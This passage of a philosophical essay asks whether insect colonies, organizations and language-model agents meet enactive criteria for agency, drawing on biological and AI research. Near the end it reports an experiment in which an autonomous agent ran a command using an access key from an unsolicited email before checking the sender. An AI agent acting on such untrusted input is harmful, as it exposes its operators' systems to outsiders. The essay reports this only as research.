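So agency in a flock or school isn't all or nothing. Stapleton and Froese may still be right that the group has no norms of its own, but for a different reason. Crowding together makes each fish safer, so the fish's own norms are enough to explain why they school. It is also hard to say what would be bad for the school. Schools under attack compress, expand, split and merge, according to *Food, fear and physics drive collective behaviour in the ocean's pelagic zone*. If a school splits in two and every fish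 survives, nothing has obviously failed. Evidence that a school has its own norm would have to come from fish keeping the school together when they would be safer leaving, and none of these experiments looked for that.

### How honeybees keep their brood warm

Ants, termites and some bees and wasps are eusocial, which means generations overlap, adults care for the young together, and most members leave reproduction to one or a few others. Stapleton and Froese find these colonies more promising candidates for agency than flocks. The workers are so specialized that they can't survive alone. Chemical markers distinguish members from outsiders, and guards at the entrance keep outsiders out. Colonies also raise their own new members, which flocks don't do while they are flocking.

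Honeybee colonies have viability conditions that biologists can measure. They keep the brood (the eggs, larvae and pupae) at 32–36 °C. *Honeybee Colony Thermoregulation* reports that if pupae stay below 32 °C for too long, many develop shrivelled wings and legs. About 40 per cent of pupae survive if kept at 37 °C throughout their development, and none survive at 38 °C.

In *Limits and mechanisms of honey bee colonial thermoregulation in the heat*, Harrison, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well colonies cope with heat by enclosing 15 hives in plastic and heating the air around them from about 29 °C to 50 °C. The bees could still come and go. The researchers stopped when the centre of the brood reached 38 °C, which typically took four and a half hours. By then the outer part of the hive had warmed by 10 °C, but the brood centre by only 2.5 °C. On a scale where 0 means the hive warms as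 much as the air and 1 means it doesn't warm at all, the brood centre scored 0.88.

That score overstates how much the bees did. Harrison and colleagues estimated that honey and wax absorbed 76 per cent of the heat the hive buffered, and the bees' bodies another 14 per cent. A hive of dead bees would have absorbed heat in the same way. Only about 10 per cent of the buffering came from active responses, with 7 per cent from bees producing less heat and 3 per cent from extra evaporation. The colony made the wax and honey, so this protection is partly its own work, like an animal's fat, but it isn't adaptivity because wax and honey don't detect anything.

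Better evidence comes from comparing colonies with and without brood. Stabentheiner, Kovac and colleagues (2021) point out in *Coping with the cold and fighting the heat* that colonies control their temperature closely when they have brood to protect and much more loosely when they don't. The amount of honey and wax is unlikely to explain that difference. Bees also let the edges of the hive cool at night while keeping the brood warm.

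A honeybee swarm, thousands of bees clinging together in the open between nests, can regulate its core temperature without a central controller, according to *Collective thermoregulation in bee clusters* (Ocko and Mahadevan, 2013). In a hive, differences among workers help keep the temperature steady. *Honey bee nest thermoregulation* (2004) compared colonies whose workers had several fathers with colonies whose workers had only one. Colonies with several fathers tended to have steadier brood temperatures, partly because their workers started fanning at different temperatures. If all the workers started at once, they would overcool the nest.

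In a test on two colonies, *The Weak Worker Hypothesis* found that the first bees to fan when hot air entered the hive were those with the lowest tolerance for heat. Perhaps a bee fans simply because she feels too hot. But the colony could still be regulating its temperature, because regulation can emerge without any member monitoring the whole colony.

The brood also has to grow into the workers that will keep the next brood warm. This is the kind of mutual dependence that organizational closure requires, and it may be precarious. Sgolastra (2025), in *Understanding Stress Response in Superorganisms*, describes a hypothesis about why colonies collapse. Workers raised in a nest that is too cool may be worse at keeping the next brood warm, so each generation is weaker than the last until the colony fails. The evidence is only partial, but if the hypothesis is right, a living colony can already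 be on course to die, like the cell with too little food. Temperature regulation can also fail outright. *Handling heatwaves* found that bumblebee colonies kept at high temperatures for two weeks fanned more but didn't cool their nests. They also produced fewer offspring, and more of their workers abandoned the colony.

### Signals that adjust the workforce

Most biologists explain colonies as self-organized, with order arising from many local interactions and no higher level of control. Canciani, Arnellos and Moreno (2019), in *Revising the Superorganism*, argue that honeybees also have such a level. A worker usually starts as a nurse, takes on other jobs in the nest, and becomes a forager after about 18 days, as her level of juvenile hormone rises. Foragers produce a substance that slows this change in younger bees. This is ordinary feedback, since the number of foragers limits the number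 of new ones.

Pheromones from the queen and brood also speed up or slow down the workers' development. The queen and brood don't move through these jobs themselves, so Canciani and colleagues call their pheromones second-order signals. They suggest that these signals help a colony that has just moved to a new nest. Such a colony will have no new workers for at least three weeks, and most of its existing workers are old, yet some foragers turn back into nurses and regrow the glands that make food for larvae. By contrast, ants of the genus *Pheidole* seem to regulate their number of soldiers only through a pheromone that the soldiers produce.

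The honeybee signals matter for agency because they are a fairly good example of the partly decoupled regulation that Barandiaran and Moreno think adaptivity needs. The queen and brood are separate from the workers' development over a few days, but over weeks they depend on the nurses who feed them. Canciani and colleagues' account of the foragers' return to nursing is an interpretation of known chemistry, and they did not test it by blocking the signals in a newly founded nest.

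### Ant colonies that lose workers

A single animal reacts differently to a touch on the head than to a touch on the tail. O’Shea-Wheller, Sendova-Franks and Franks (2015), in *Differentiated Anti-Predation Responses in a Superorganism*, asked whether an ant colony does something similar. They collected 30 colonies of *Temnothorax albipennis*, each with a queen and 12 to 268 workers. These ants will leave an intact nest if they find a better one. The researchers put each colony in a poor nest and then offered it a good one nearby and an excellent one farther away.

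Before the choice began, the researchers simulated predators by removing ants with a fine brush. In ten colonies, they removed every scout that left the nest during a 30-minute period. In another ten, they removed the same proportion of ants from inside the nest. These twenty colonies lost 16 per cent of their workers on average, while the last ten lost none. The researchers then counted the ants in the new nests every ten minutes for two hours.

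Colonies that had lost scouts moved into the good nest more slowly than untouched colonies, and colonies that had lost ants from inside moved faster. In the final comparison, the share of the colony in the new nest was about 50 percentage points higher after losses inside the nest than after losses outside it. Each response seems suited to its threat, since a colony has reason to stay in when a predator is outside and to leave when one is inside.

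Some of the difference may have simpler causes. Colonies without their scouts had fewer ants to find the new nest, although O'Shea-Wheller and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the main reason, because these ants switch jobs easily. The researchers also lifted a cover to reach the ants inside, but didn't do this to the untouched colonies, so the disturbance alone might have started the evacuation. An easy check would be to lift the cover without removing any ants.

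The response to missing scouts can depend on a simple cue. In related species, ants in the nest monitor how often returning scouts bump into them. According to PBS's *how ants respond to predators suggests superorganism capabilities*, when the biologist Deborah Gordon removed the scouts and dropped small glass beads into the nest entrances instead, the colonies kept sending out scouts. This counts as a mistake by the colony, because sending ants out to be eaten is bad for it.

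### Whose norms are they?

Self-interest could explain much, though not all, of what the ants did. An ant is less likely to be eaten if she stays inside when her nestmates don't return, or if she leaves a nest with a predator in it. But a worker concerned only with her own safety would leave the queen behind, and workers carry the queen to the new nest, usually about halfway through the move.

Biologists have usually explained such behaviour by kin selection, in which a worker who doesn't reproduce can still pass on copies of her genes by helping relatives who do. Others, including Nowak and colleagues, give more weight to selection between groups, in which cohesive colonies outcompete less cohesive ones. Either process could explain how workers came to carry their queens, but not whether the colony has norms, because in the enactive account norms depend on how a system maintains itself now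 and not on how it evolved. A colony needs its queen to produce new workers, although an individual worker can live out her life without one.

In one hive, which Harrison and colleagues left out of their data, the workers' interests conflicted with the colony's. The researchers failed to stop the heating in time, and more than 90 per cent of the adult bees left. The queen stayed in the brood area at 42 °C and died within a week. Leaving got the workers out of the heat but was disastrous for the colony. This was a single accident, but it illustrates a standard that belongs to the colony and that its members can fail to meet while protecting themselves. The fish experiments provide no comparable case. On this evidence, the argument for norms is considerably stronger for honeybee colonies than for schools of fish.

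Stapleton and Froese still hesitate to call colonies full individuals, because only behaviour holds them together. They say that an ant colony moves by each ant moving individually. This isn't quite true of *Temnothorax albipennis*, whose queen is carried, and it isn't a strong objection anyway, since an animal also moves only because its muscle cells contract. The better reason for caution is that a colony's parts can scatter, as the overheated bees did.

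### Does a body take agency away from its cells?

A multicellular body is far more tightly integrated than a colony. A dog is clearly an agent, but Stapleton and Froese ask whether its cells are agents too. Each cell produces and maintains itself, much as a bacterium does, so it meets the individuality condition. It is less clear whether it meets the other two, interactional asymmetry and normativity. The body controls much of what a cell does, including when it divides, and can even cause it to kill itself (apoptosis). Cancer can develop when cells escape this control. A cell that destroys itself for the body's sake hardly seems to be following a norm of its own.

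Stapleton and Froese therefore place swarms and bodies at opposite ends of a spectrum. A swarm may be too loosely integrated to be an agent, while a body may be so tightly integrated that its parts are no longer agents. Insect colonies fall in between, which makes them the clearest example of agents that together form another agent. This ranking follows from the requirement that both the whole and its parts be agents, so it doesn't imply that a colony is more of an agent than a dog.

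They also give a reason to think that cells keep some agency. A cell normally deals with the fluid and other cells around it rather than with the body as a whole, and it may still regulate its own exchanges with those surroundings. Peck and Chemero (2024), in *Questioning Two Common Assumptions concerning Group Agency and Group Cognition*, draw on similar ideas from the biologist Michael Levin, who describes a body as many layers of parts that solve problems together and adapt when conditions change. On this view, a body works because its parts are competent, so it doesn't have to take over everything they do.

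Worker ants can't survive alone, yet Stapleton and Froese count them as agents, so dependence on the whole can't disqualify a cell from being an agent. Apoptosis, or programmed cell death, is a better reason, but workers also sacrifice themselves to defend the nest. If self-sacrifice on command rules out a liver cell, it should count to some extent against a worker ant. Canciani and colleagues report that individual insects become simpler as their colonies become more complex, so agency may gradually shift from the members to the colony.

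### Degrees of agency and points of view

Stapleton and Froese conclude that agency is a matter of degree. A system can be more or less of an individual, more or less in control of its exchanges with its environment, and more or less guided by its own norms. These can vary separately for a group and its members. They can also vary over time while the system remains an agent. For example, a bacterium alternates between swimming and drifting, and a lizard that plays dead lets a cat push it around until the cat loses interest.

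Timescale also affects what people notice. Plants don't seem to act at normal speed, but sped-up film shows them climbing, grasping and strangling one another. An ant colony takes hours to move to a new nest, so someone who watched for a minute might see only ants wandering about.

Treating all three conditions as matters of degree is a sensible correction to a checklist, but it weakens the case against counting flocks as agents. A school of fish that tightens under threat may meet the normativity condition to a small degree, and Stapleton and Froese offer no way to measure how small. They still hold that a system that never meets the conditions isn't an agent.

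They also distinguish collective agency from collective subjectivity, which means that the group has a single point of view from which things matter to it. They treat whether the group is conscious as a separate question. In their view, a group must be an agent to have a point of view, but it also needs a specialized subsystem that monitors and regulates its internal state. In animals, this subsystem is part of the nervous system, and we experience its activity as emotion. They think a group could hardly sustain such a subsystem unless its members were physically joined into one living body. An ant colony could therefore be an agent without having a point of view.

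The demand for physical connection is the weakest step in the argument. Honeybee pheromones carry information about the brood and the queen around the nest and adjust what the workers do, although no tissue joins the bees. Stapleton and Froese could reply that these signals are too slow or too unstable to do what a nervous system does. But then the requirements would be speed and stability, and physical connection would only be the usual way to meet them.

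## Are human organizations agents?

Worker ants can't survive without their colony, but most employees would survive the end of their company, and many people belong to several organizations at once. So if a company is an agent, the reason can't be that its members would die without it. In *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, Lewis-Martin (2022) looks instead for organizational closure among the members' activities.

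He distinguishes group agents, such as companies, political parties and universities, from "mere collectives", such as reading groups and couples, which do only what their members jointly intend. A group agent constrains its members. He argues that strikes would make no sense if a company's aims always matched those of its workers, and that nothing fundamental changed at Apple when Steve Jobs died. The Apple example shows that a company can outlast an important member. Strikes are weaker evidence, because they could just be conflicts between workers and owners.

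On his account, a group is an individual if its activities produce and sustain one another. Anything that supports these activities without depending on them is part of the environment, as the Sun is for a plant. He therefore places property law outside the company. He also places customers outside it, because a business needs them much as an organism needs food.

### From two painters to a university

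The philosopher Raimo Tuomela holds that two people, John and Jane, form a group agent when they agree to paint their house together, because they and others accept that they do. Lewis-Martin disagrees, because Jane can carry on painting if John hurts himself, so her activity doesn't depend on his. That is true of painting, but it makes whether they form a group agent depend on the job. If John and Jane were carrying a wardrobe downstairs, neither could continue without the other, and it would be strange if that made them a group agent.

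Suppose they set up a house-painting company instead, in which John finds the customers and Jane paints. Each depends on the other's work, so if either stops, the company runs out of money unless someone hires a replacement. Lewis-Martin thinks this company may well be a group agent, in which John and Jane hold positions that other people could fill.

Hiring matters more than the division of labour under the stricter test of closure of constraints. The company uses up bookings and wages as materials. Its positions are better candidates for constraints because they channel the work and outlast each job. A company that recruits and trains people to fill its positions is therefore maintaining its own constraints. John and Jane don't need to do this until one of them leaves.

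Lewis-Martin adds that if John left and Jane did both jobs herself, the group agent would disintegrate and only Jane would remain. Closure doesn't explain this, since bookings would still lead to painting, and painting would still bring in the money that keeps the business going. The company would no longer be a group, but if its organization makes it an individual, the same individual could continue with one member and become a group again when Jane hired somebody.

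Lewis-Martin's most surprising case comes from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. People on a beach form a human chain to get a lifebelt to a struggling swimmer. List and Pettit say the chain isn't an agent because it has no single system of belief and desire, but Lewis-Martin says it is. He considers it closed and precarious because, if somebody in the middle loses their grip, the chain breaks and half the rescuers are in danger. He doesn't mind that it lasts only a few minutes, because different agents have different timescales.

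He is right that a short life is no objection, but the rescuers don't sustain one another's efforts in the way his definition requires. Each rescuer's strength comes from their own body, and holding on to the others only tires them. A stone arch also collapses if one stone falls out, but nobody would say that the stones produce and sustain one another. The example shows only that the whole fails when a part fails, and that condition is much easier to satisfy than closure.

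The chain's norms are a further problem. Lewis-Martin says that the chain is oriented toward saving the swimmer, but once the swimmer is safe, the rescuers let go. Since meeting this standard ends the chain, the standard can't come from what the chain needs in order to persist. It comes from the rescuers. Lewis-Martin set out to explain only individuality, and here he moves too quickly from individuality to agency.

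Universities are much better candidates. Lewis-Martin argues that teachers and researchers need administrators, managers and students, who need them in turn, and that the university would soon run down if any of these activities stopped. That is an exaggeration, since some colleges teach without doing much research, and he mentions that All Souls College in Oxford has no undergraduates. But closure doesn't require every activity to be indispensable. Universities also renew some of their own constraints, as when lecturers train doctoral students who later become lecturers. Many of those students find jobs elsewhere, so universities may renew this constraint collectively more than individually.

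It is less clear why students are inside a university if customers are outside a business. Lewis-Martin's rule is to ask whether the organization sustains the activity it depends on. People want their houses painted whether or not John and Jane are in business, so their customers are outside it. The answer is less obvious for a company whose years of advertising created the demand for its product.

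### Does an organization have to be precarious?

Lewis-Martin treats precariousness as less important than closure. The precariousness condition is meant to exclude things like crystals, which form through chemical interactions and then persist without doing anything. He thinks counting a crystal as an individual would be harmless, because the crystal would still fail the other two conditions for agency, and he expects all real agents to be precarious.

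But the normativity condition can exclude the crystal only when combined with precariousness, and Lewis-Martin himself says that precariousness produces an agent's normative demands. An organization that would persist whatever happened would have nothing at stake.

Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, quotes a definition by Di Paolo and Thompson in which a precarious system constantly has to "buy time" against the tendencies of its own parts. If agency requires precariousness, we also have to check whether an organization does this. A university does when it replaces staff who retire. The rescue chain doesn't, although it would come closer if rested people took over from tired ones. A company that exists only as an entry in a register may last for years without anybody working for it, which makes it more like a crystal, since a crystal also lasts without upkeep.

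The parts that run down must be activities rather than people. When a company goes bankrupt, its bookkeeper can join another, but the work of keeping the bankrupt company's books stops. This also answers the worry about people who belong to several organizations, because each organization can have different activities of the same person as its parts.

### What is good for a company?

Lewis-Martin, in *The Normativity of Group Agents*, asks where an organization's norms come from. He starts with the French philosopher and physician Georges Canguilhem, who held that a living thing is normal only in relation to its environment. Canguilhem's example was a butterfly species whose dark form stood out to birds against tree bark but thrived in industrial areas, where there were fewer birds. Lewis-Martin combines this with the enactive idea of viability. On his view, an organization's minimal norms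 depend on what it needs to keep going in its present environment, and an action is good for the organization if it makes failure more remote.

Companies follow market trends, look for cheaper materials and labour, and may lobby against laws that would stop them from outsourcing. Lewis-Martin presents lobbying as an agent changing its environment to remain viable, so it is also some evidence of interactional asymmetry. He is more cautious about sense-making. An analyst who studies customer feedback notices what matters to the company, but Lewis-Martin leaves open whether the company itself can notice it.

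Members can bring in further norms. A fast-food chain might close on Sundays because of its founders' religion, or a clothing company might pay more for ethically sourced materials. Lewis-Martin thinks an organization can keep such norms as long as they don't threaten its survival, but that they will always be under pressure. He therefore expects moral conditions inside organizations to get worse unless something in their environment prevents it.

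He also explains how organizations get people to act against their own interests, for instance by working towards sales targets that harm their wellbeing. People need wages and want the approval of friends and family. When they take a job, they agree to do what it involves, and the division of labour may hide what the work is for. Ideas about "contributing to society" make people ashamed to be without work. The organization depends on these pressures, but most of them come from outside it.

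The philosopher Herlinde Pauer-Studer thinks an organization's identity includes all the aims it has adopted. On this view, if a company promises to respect workers' rights and then moves production to countries where workers have little protection, it becomes incoherent. Lewis-Martin replies that the company will still exist, and will be more profitable than before. This is a good reason to separate what an organization says it values from what it needs.

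But he moves too easily from viability to profit. A company has to cover its costs, and some extra money protects it against bad years, but profit paid out to shareholders doesn't. Suppose the owners close a viable company because they can make more money by selling its buildings. This succeeds by the owners' standard but fails completely by the standard of the company's viability. Maximizing profit therefore looks more like a norm the owners have brought in than one that comes from the company's own organization.

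Cases like this could help show whether companies have norms of their own. If managers and staff resisted the closure only to save their jobs, their own interests would explain the resistance. As with schools of fish, stronger evidence would come from members who keep the group going against their own interests. A researcher would also have to rule out that these members were following the owners' wishes or acting out of loyalty to colleagues. Lewis-Martin's examples illustrate his theory, but he doesn't compare organizations in this way. One could also test his prediction about moral pressure by checking whether companies close to bankruptcy give up their ethical commitments sooner than prosperous ones.

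### Does a group need living members?

The people in a company are alive, but the company itself isn't. Tomczyk argues that this doesn't prevent it from being autonomous, because none of Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions mentions life. She begins with a person using a device such as a smartphone, where each continually affects what the other does. In her view, the two together can meet all three conditions, even though only the person is alive.

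She then extends the argument to groups. Their members can talk about how the group is doing and change their behaviour accordingly, which molecules in a cell can't do. The group's unity therefore depends on language as well as physical processes. But she also says the living members are directly responsible for meeting the asymmetry and normativity conditions.

The members of an organization may only do the work, as muscle cells do when an animal moves, in which case the norms could still belong to the group. Or the members may supply the norms too, in which case it is hard to see why the group should count as an agent in addition to them. Tomczyk's example of a person with a device suggests the second reading, because the person's intention gives the pair its purpose. Lewis-Martin's cases of organizations acting against their members' interests favour the first, but only if the owners'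 interests can't explain those actions.

A group with no living members couldn't borrow norms from its members on either reading. It might still be an agent, since a bacterium has norms although its molecules aren't alive. Like a bacterium, a group of programs or machines would need an organization that produced norms without help from its parts. Tomczyk's argument about human groups can't show that any such group exists. She doesn't rule out artificial agents, but leaves them for separate treatment. She says that designers would have to give them considerable room to produce and maintain themselves.

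### Organizations made of decisions

Sociologists have argued for decades about whether social systems are autopoietic, or self-producing. Tomczyk reports two objections by John Mingers. The first is that organizations don't produce their members, who come from other biological and physical processes. The second is that members can't define an organization's boundary, because people can join, leave or belong to several organizations at once.

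The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann avoided both problems by excluding people from social systems. *The Communicative Constitution of the World* (Grothe-Hammer, 2022) explains that for Luhmann these systems consist only of communications. A communication combines some information, an utterance that conveys it, and an understanding that somebody has uttered something. It takes effect only when a later communication builds on it, so communications form a chain that no single person controls.

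Organizations consist of decisions, which are a kind of communication. "We are hiring candidate A" is a decision because it also conveys that the organization could have hired candidate B. Colleagues can treat even arriving late for work as a decision if it causes trouble. Conveying an alternative invites people to reject the decision, but in an organization they can do so only by making another decision. Each decision thus calls for more, and the organization continues as a series of decisions.

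Mingers objects that Luhmann doesn't explain how communications arise from the people who take part in them. A related difficulty is that if each decision is only followed by the next, the stream of decisions, like the water cycle, lacks closure of constraints.

Luhmann's "decision premises" are a better candidate. They include rules, goals, lines of communication and personnel arrangements, and they guide many later decisions without being used up. For example, an appointment rule determines who joins a board, the board decides how the organization spends its money, and some of that money pays the staff who apply the rule. If such rules lapse when nobody applies or renews them, they could form a closed set of constraints. A researcher could look for such a set by suspending one rule and seeing which others deteriorate.

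On this view, an organization's members belong to its environment, much as human labour does in Kauffman's model of the economy. But according to Grothe-Hammer, communication still requires at least two human beings, one to utter something and another to understand it. Luhmann's theory, as Grothe-Hammer presents it, therefore doesn't show that an organization could exist without people.

### Norms from outside, and the organism metaphor

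Steiner and Stewart (2009) are enactive researchers, but they think that social norms usually exist before the people who follow them begin to interact. People inherit a language, laws and manners that are largely independent of any individual. These restrict old activities, but they also make new ones possible, such as making a promise or opening a bank account. Steiner and Stewart are reluctant to describe this social order as autonomous.

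Their view casts doubt on an example that Tomczyk takes from Dave Elder-Vass. Elder-Vass points out that a queue makes people wait their turn, which no person in it could do alone, and Tomczyk adds that the queue itself produces this norm. But most people in a queue learned the norm long before they joined it, so the queue applies the norm, and perhaps strengthens it a little, rather than creating it.

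Organizations also take many of their norms from outside. What counts as a contract, a debt or a bankruptcy depends on the law, so a legislature can change the conditions under which a company fails, but not those under which a bacterium starves. Lewis-Martin accepts that the law is part of a company's environment, but replies that drug cartels and other illegal organizations exist without legal approval. So an organization doesn't need legal recognition, but the example doesn't show how much of an ordinary company's viability comes from its own organization and how much from rules that other people have made.

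*Deflating Autonomy* rejects both Steiner and Stewart's view and De Jaegher and Di Paolo's. It denies that organizational closure applies to most human cognition, and instead emphasizes how infants learn to connect their own experience with shared resources such as language and institutions. The argument is about how people think, so it leaves open whether a university could be organizationally closed even if its members' thinking isn't.

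On a page about his research, Di Paolo (2008) defends Varela's reluctance to apply autopoiesis to anything except living things. He warns that treating organizations too much like organisms can encourage people to see their members as replaceable components and ignore the members' autonomy. His clearest counterexamples are self-managed businesses and factories in Argentina and elsewhere in Latin America. He thinks the broader idea of autonomy can describe them better, because it allows for tensions between individuals, the organization and its surroundings.

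Di Paolo (2010), in *Overcoming Autopoiesis*, adds G. K. Chesterton's point that doctors may disagree about what is wrong with a patient but agree about what a healthy body is, whereas people who talk about a sick society disagree about what a healthy one would be like. Canguilhem (2012), in *Writings on medicine*, also observes that people compare societies with organisms mainly because they are looking for remedies for social ills.

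Lewis-Martin describes John and Jane as replaceable, so Di Paolo's warning applies to him, but he doesn't recommend treating people that way. He wants to explain why organizations do harm even when their members object. Chesterton's point doesn't undermine his theory as long as "good for the company" means only that something helps the company persist. A company's survival may be bad for its workers and everybody else.

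### Who is responsible?

Lewis-Martin says that if a group of friends commits a crime, we can work out what each of them did and hold them responsible for it. If one was coerced, another person did the coercing, so at least one person is always fully responsible. But when a company commits a crime, its structure may have put pressure on everyone involved. He suggests that some individuals may deserve lighter treatment, that perhaps nobody should bear the full force of the law, and that the company itself must also be dealt with.

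The rescue chain shows why it matters which groups count as agents. Suppose a rescuer lets go on purpose and the swimmer drowns. The rescuer is clearly to blame, and it would be absurd to blame them less because the chain was a group agent. Lewis-Martin could answer that nothing in the chain forced the rescuer to let go. But then blame depends on the pressure on the person, and calling the group an agent adds little.

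Minimal agency isn't enough for moral responsibility. A bacterium is an agent, but nobody blames it for causing an infection. The classification can, however, suggest where to intervene. Lewis-Martin argues that companies can't feel shame or fear, so it makes little sense to reason with them as if they were people. If outsourcing to badly protected workers helps companies survive, replacing one greedy manager will probably change little, whereas new laws or strikes might change what companies must do to survive. He insists that individual guilt is a separate issue, and that people can be complicit in what their organizations do. *The Halls Have Eyes* (Lewis-Martin, 2023) takes the account further into political philosophy and the study of how groups shape what people know.

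### Machines as parts of a company

Tuomela's theory requires the members of a group to accept its aims together. Lewis-Martin objects that many employees know little about their organization's aims, and that much of the work no longer involves employees. In factories, machines make parts and other machines repair them, while software runs websites, places advertisements and collects data. Lewis-Martin says that a group agent need not have any members, drawing on Jonas's observation that people can divide a task into steps simple enough for machines.

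His claim that machines are parts of a company follows from his account, which doesn't restrict what an organization can be made of. The claim also fits closure of constraints. A self-service checkout channels sales without being used up by them, and the company spends some of the income on repairing it. The checkout is therefore part of the company, roughly as a heart is part of an animal. Being part of the company doesn't make the checkout an agent, and it wouldn't make a language model that the company used and maintained an agent either.

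The further claim that a company could do without people altogether needs more support. In all of Lewis-Martin's examples, people still help keep the machines going. Even his self-service checkouts need staff to look after them and customers to do the cashier's job. His account places those customers outside the company, although they do some of its work.

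## Is a single language model an agent in this sense?

Some parts of a collective are agents, such as a worker ant in a colony, and others are not, such as a self-service checkout in a company. The kind of collective that language models could form depends on whether a single model is more like the ant or the checkout.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, applied the 2009 definition to ChatGPT. They concluded from how the program works that it fails the individuality and normativity conditions and partly fails interactional asymmetry.

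### How a chatbot produces a reply

Their main example is OpenAI's GPT-3, because later models keep its basic design. The program splits the text into tokens, chunks of about four characters each. Each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary has a list of 12,288 numbers, and related words have similar lists. These lists pass through 96 blocks in sequence. In each block, an "attention" step mixes information from different places in the text, and a neural network transforms the result. The program then gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next and draws one according to these probabilities. Given "Elephants don't play", it might draw "chess". It adds the new token to the text and repeats the procedure until it draws a token that marks the end.

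The mixing and transforming depend on 175 billion parameters, also called weights. In training, the model predicts the next token of an existing text, and an algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Further training uses people's ratings of the model's answers. After that, the parameters stay fixed, even during conversations. Barandiaran and Almendros compare GPT-3 to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to know what he is doing.

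### The verdict on each condition

They question the model's individuality partly because people build and maintain it and decide where it runs. Dependence alone wouldn't disqualify it, since a kitten also depends on its mother. Their stronger reason is that a language model's activity doesn't produce the model or even directly affect it. GPT-3's parameters are the same after a million conversations as after none, whereas a bacterium that stops metabolizing loses its membrane. They also find it hard to say whether the system is the text being transformed, the fixed operations that transform it, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is processing.

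The model fails the normativity condition because nothing in it deteriorates if it answers badly, and because the measure of error used to train it came from outside. They add that ChatGPT doesn't detect its mistakes unless someone asks it to check. This is a weaker reason, because they also report that newer "reasoning" models have such checking built in. Detecting errors also isn't enough to meet the condition, since a spelling checker does so without being affected by them.

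It is less clear whether a language model meets the condition of interactional asymmetry. Barandiaran and Almendros call the model reactive because a prompt starts it and it has no internal state. But each token it produces becomes part of its next input, so it partly shapes the conditions under which it continues. They accept that memory and tools increase this effect.

The claim about internal state needs correcting, because a language model does have one while it runs. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains that a model stores the results of its attention steps in a cache and draws on them for every later token. In Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, predicting the 101st token uses 64,000 links to earlier positions. Some of the information they carry resembles a plan. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude write a line to rhyme with one ending in "grab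 it", and found a representation of "rabbit" active before Claude had begun the line. If the provider's software discards the cache, the same model can rebuild it almost exactly from the transcript. Having this internal state removes one objection about interactional asymmetry, but it doesn't help with individuality, because the cache does nothing to maintain the weights or the hardware.

### A library that talks

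Barandiaran and Almendros distinguish an operation, whose function somebody else defines, from an action, which the agent itself defines. Summarizing an article can be either, depending on who or what does it. They describe a language model as an automaton that carries out operations in language, a "library-that-talks", but they don't conclude that it is trivial. Its output has the structure of purposeful writing because it learned from texts people wrote for a purpose, although whether that purpose is achieved makes no difference to the model. Further training keeps the output within bounds people find acceptable.

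Barandiaran and Almendros expect a language model to change the agency of the people who use it, sometimes more intimately than an assistant or a notebook does. When a writer uses autocomplete, the model continues the sentence in the writer's own style, and the writer may accept the words as what they meant to say. Barandiaran and Almendros call this "midtended" agency, because the intention forms partly between the person and the machine. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes something similar as "agency-loaning", in which users lend the model a direction that it amplifies.

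Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026), in *Incorporating Machine-Others*, reach the same conclusion about more recent systems, including ones that carry out errands. They call a conversation with a model "susceptive" rather than participatory sense-making, because only the person is autonomous and the person has to do all the work of making meaning. They suspect that a partner who offers less resistance leaves the person with more interpretive work. For example, in chat logs that Rasenberg and colleagues studied, users who said they would send files immediately got a long, useless answer, and they learned to word their prompts to prevent this "rushing". Those users were early adopters of ChatGPT, so better models may require less of this work, but the imbalance would remain because only the person has anything at stake. Cuffari and colleagues leave open whether these conversations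 increase or reduce the user's autonomy.

### Memory, long runs, initiative and tools

Cuffari and colleagues also say that these interactions don't happen unless a person prompts them. This is true of a chatbot, but less so of systems that start on a schedule. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six such systems on the open internet for about twelve weeks, with the 2009 definition in mind. Each used a language model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Software called OpenClaw started each system at intervals, loaded text files describing its identity and how it should act, and connected it to messaging channels and other tools.

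Memory bears on individuality. One agent, sami, rewrote the file that described it, and the software loaded the new version the next time sami woke. Sami's actions therefore affected what it later became, which isn't true of GPT-3. The file also guided the activity that produced new memories, and a background process used those memories to propose changes to the file. The file and the memories resemble a closed set of two constraints, except that neither would decay without the other. If sami never woke again, both would remain on a disk unchanged, whereas a cell's membrane breaks down unless the cell maintains it. Masumori and colleagues claim neither closure nor autopoiesis.

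They did find that the agents grew more distinct. A score for how well the agents' self-directed output separated into six clusters rose from near zero in early April to a peak in mid-May, then settled well above where it began. The agents ran on four different models, which may account for some of the separation, though probably not for its growth. But being able to tell the agents apart by their output doesn't show that any of them maintains a boundary.

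Running for a long time is also relevant to individuality, but only if the system's own activity keeps it running. Masumori and colleagues tried to achieve this by giving each agent a budget. Every call to the language model cost money, and an agent that used up its initial $600 would count as dead. None earned enough to keep going, so from 9 May the researchers paid a basic income of $15 a day. In mid-June, sami sold a book of its essays for $5, a third of one day's basic income. If an agent ran out of money, its files would survive, and somebody could top up its account a year later. Some organisms can also be frozen and revived, so being restartable isn't decisive. A more important difference is that an active organism has to keep rebuilding itself, whereas people maintain these agents' model and hardware even when the agents are active.

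Initiative bears on interactional asymmetry. Masumori and colleagues counted a message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes, and such messages came to dominate. The rise followed a change to the instructions in late April, when the researchers removed a clause telling the agents that they had no independent goals and instead described them as artificial life. They acknowledge that they can't separate the agents' own development from the effect of the new wording. A timer also woke the agents, but this doesn't rule out agency, since an animal that wakes at dawn can still act.

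The timer provides better evidence than the messages. At first it woke sami every five minutes, and sami spent most of its daily budget waking up and going back to sleep until the researchers lengthened the interval. Later they let the agents set the interval themselves. An agent that changes how often it wakes alters a condition of its own coupling with the world, as equation 3 of the 2009 definition requires. Waking less often when money was short would resemble adaptive regulation, but Masumori and colleagues don't compare the intervals with the agents' balances.

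Tools widen this asymmetry, because an agent that can write code can give itself new ways to act. They also give outsiders new ways to influence the agent. An agent called liv accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent the email. Animals fall for lures too, so this doesn't count against agency. The agents responded by recording how far they trusted each contact.

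A system like sami therefore goes a long way towards meeting the asymmetry condition, but its memory and long life don't satisfy the individuality condition. It doesn't meet the normativity condition either, since running out of money counts as failure only because the researchers decided it would. Masumori and colleagues also observe that a model good at solving the problems people give it is much worse at finding and solving the problems it must solve to keep itself going.

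### What would the individual be?

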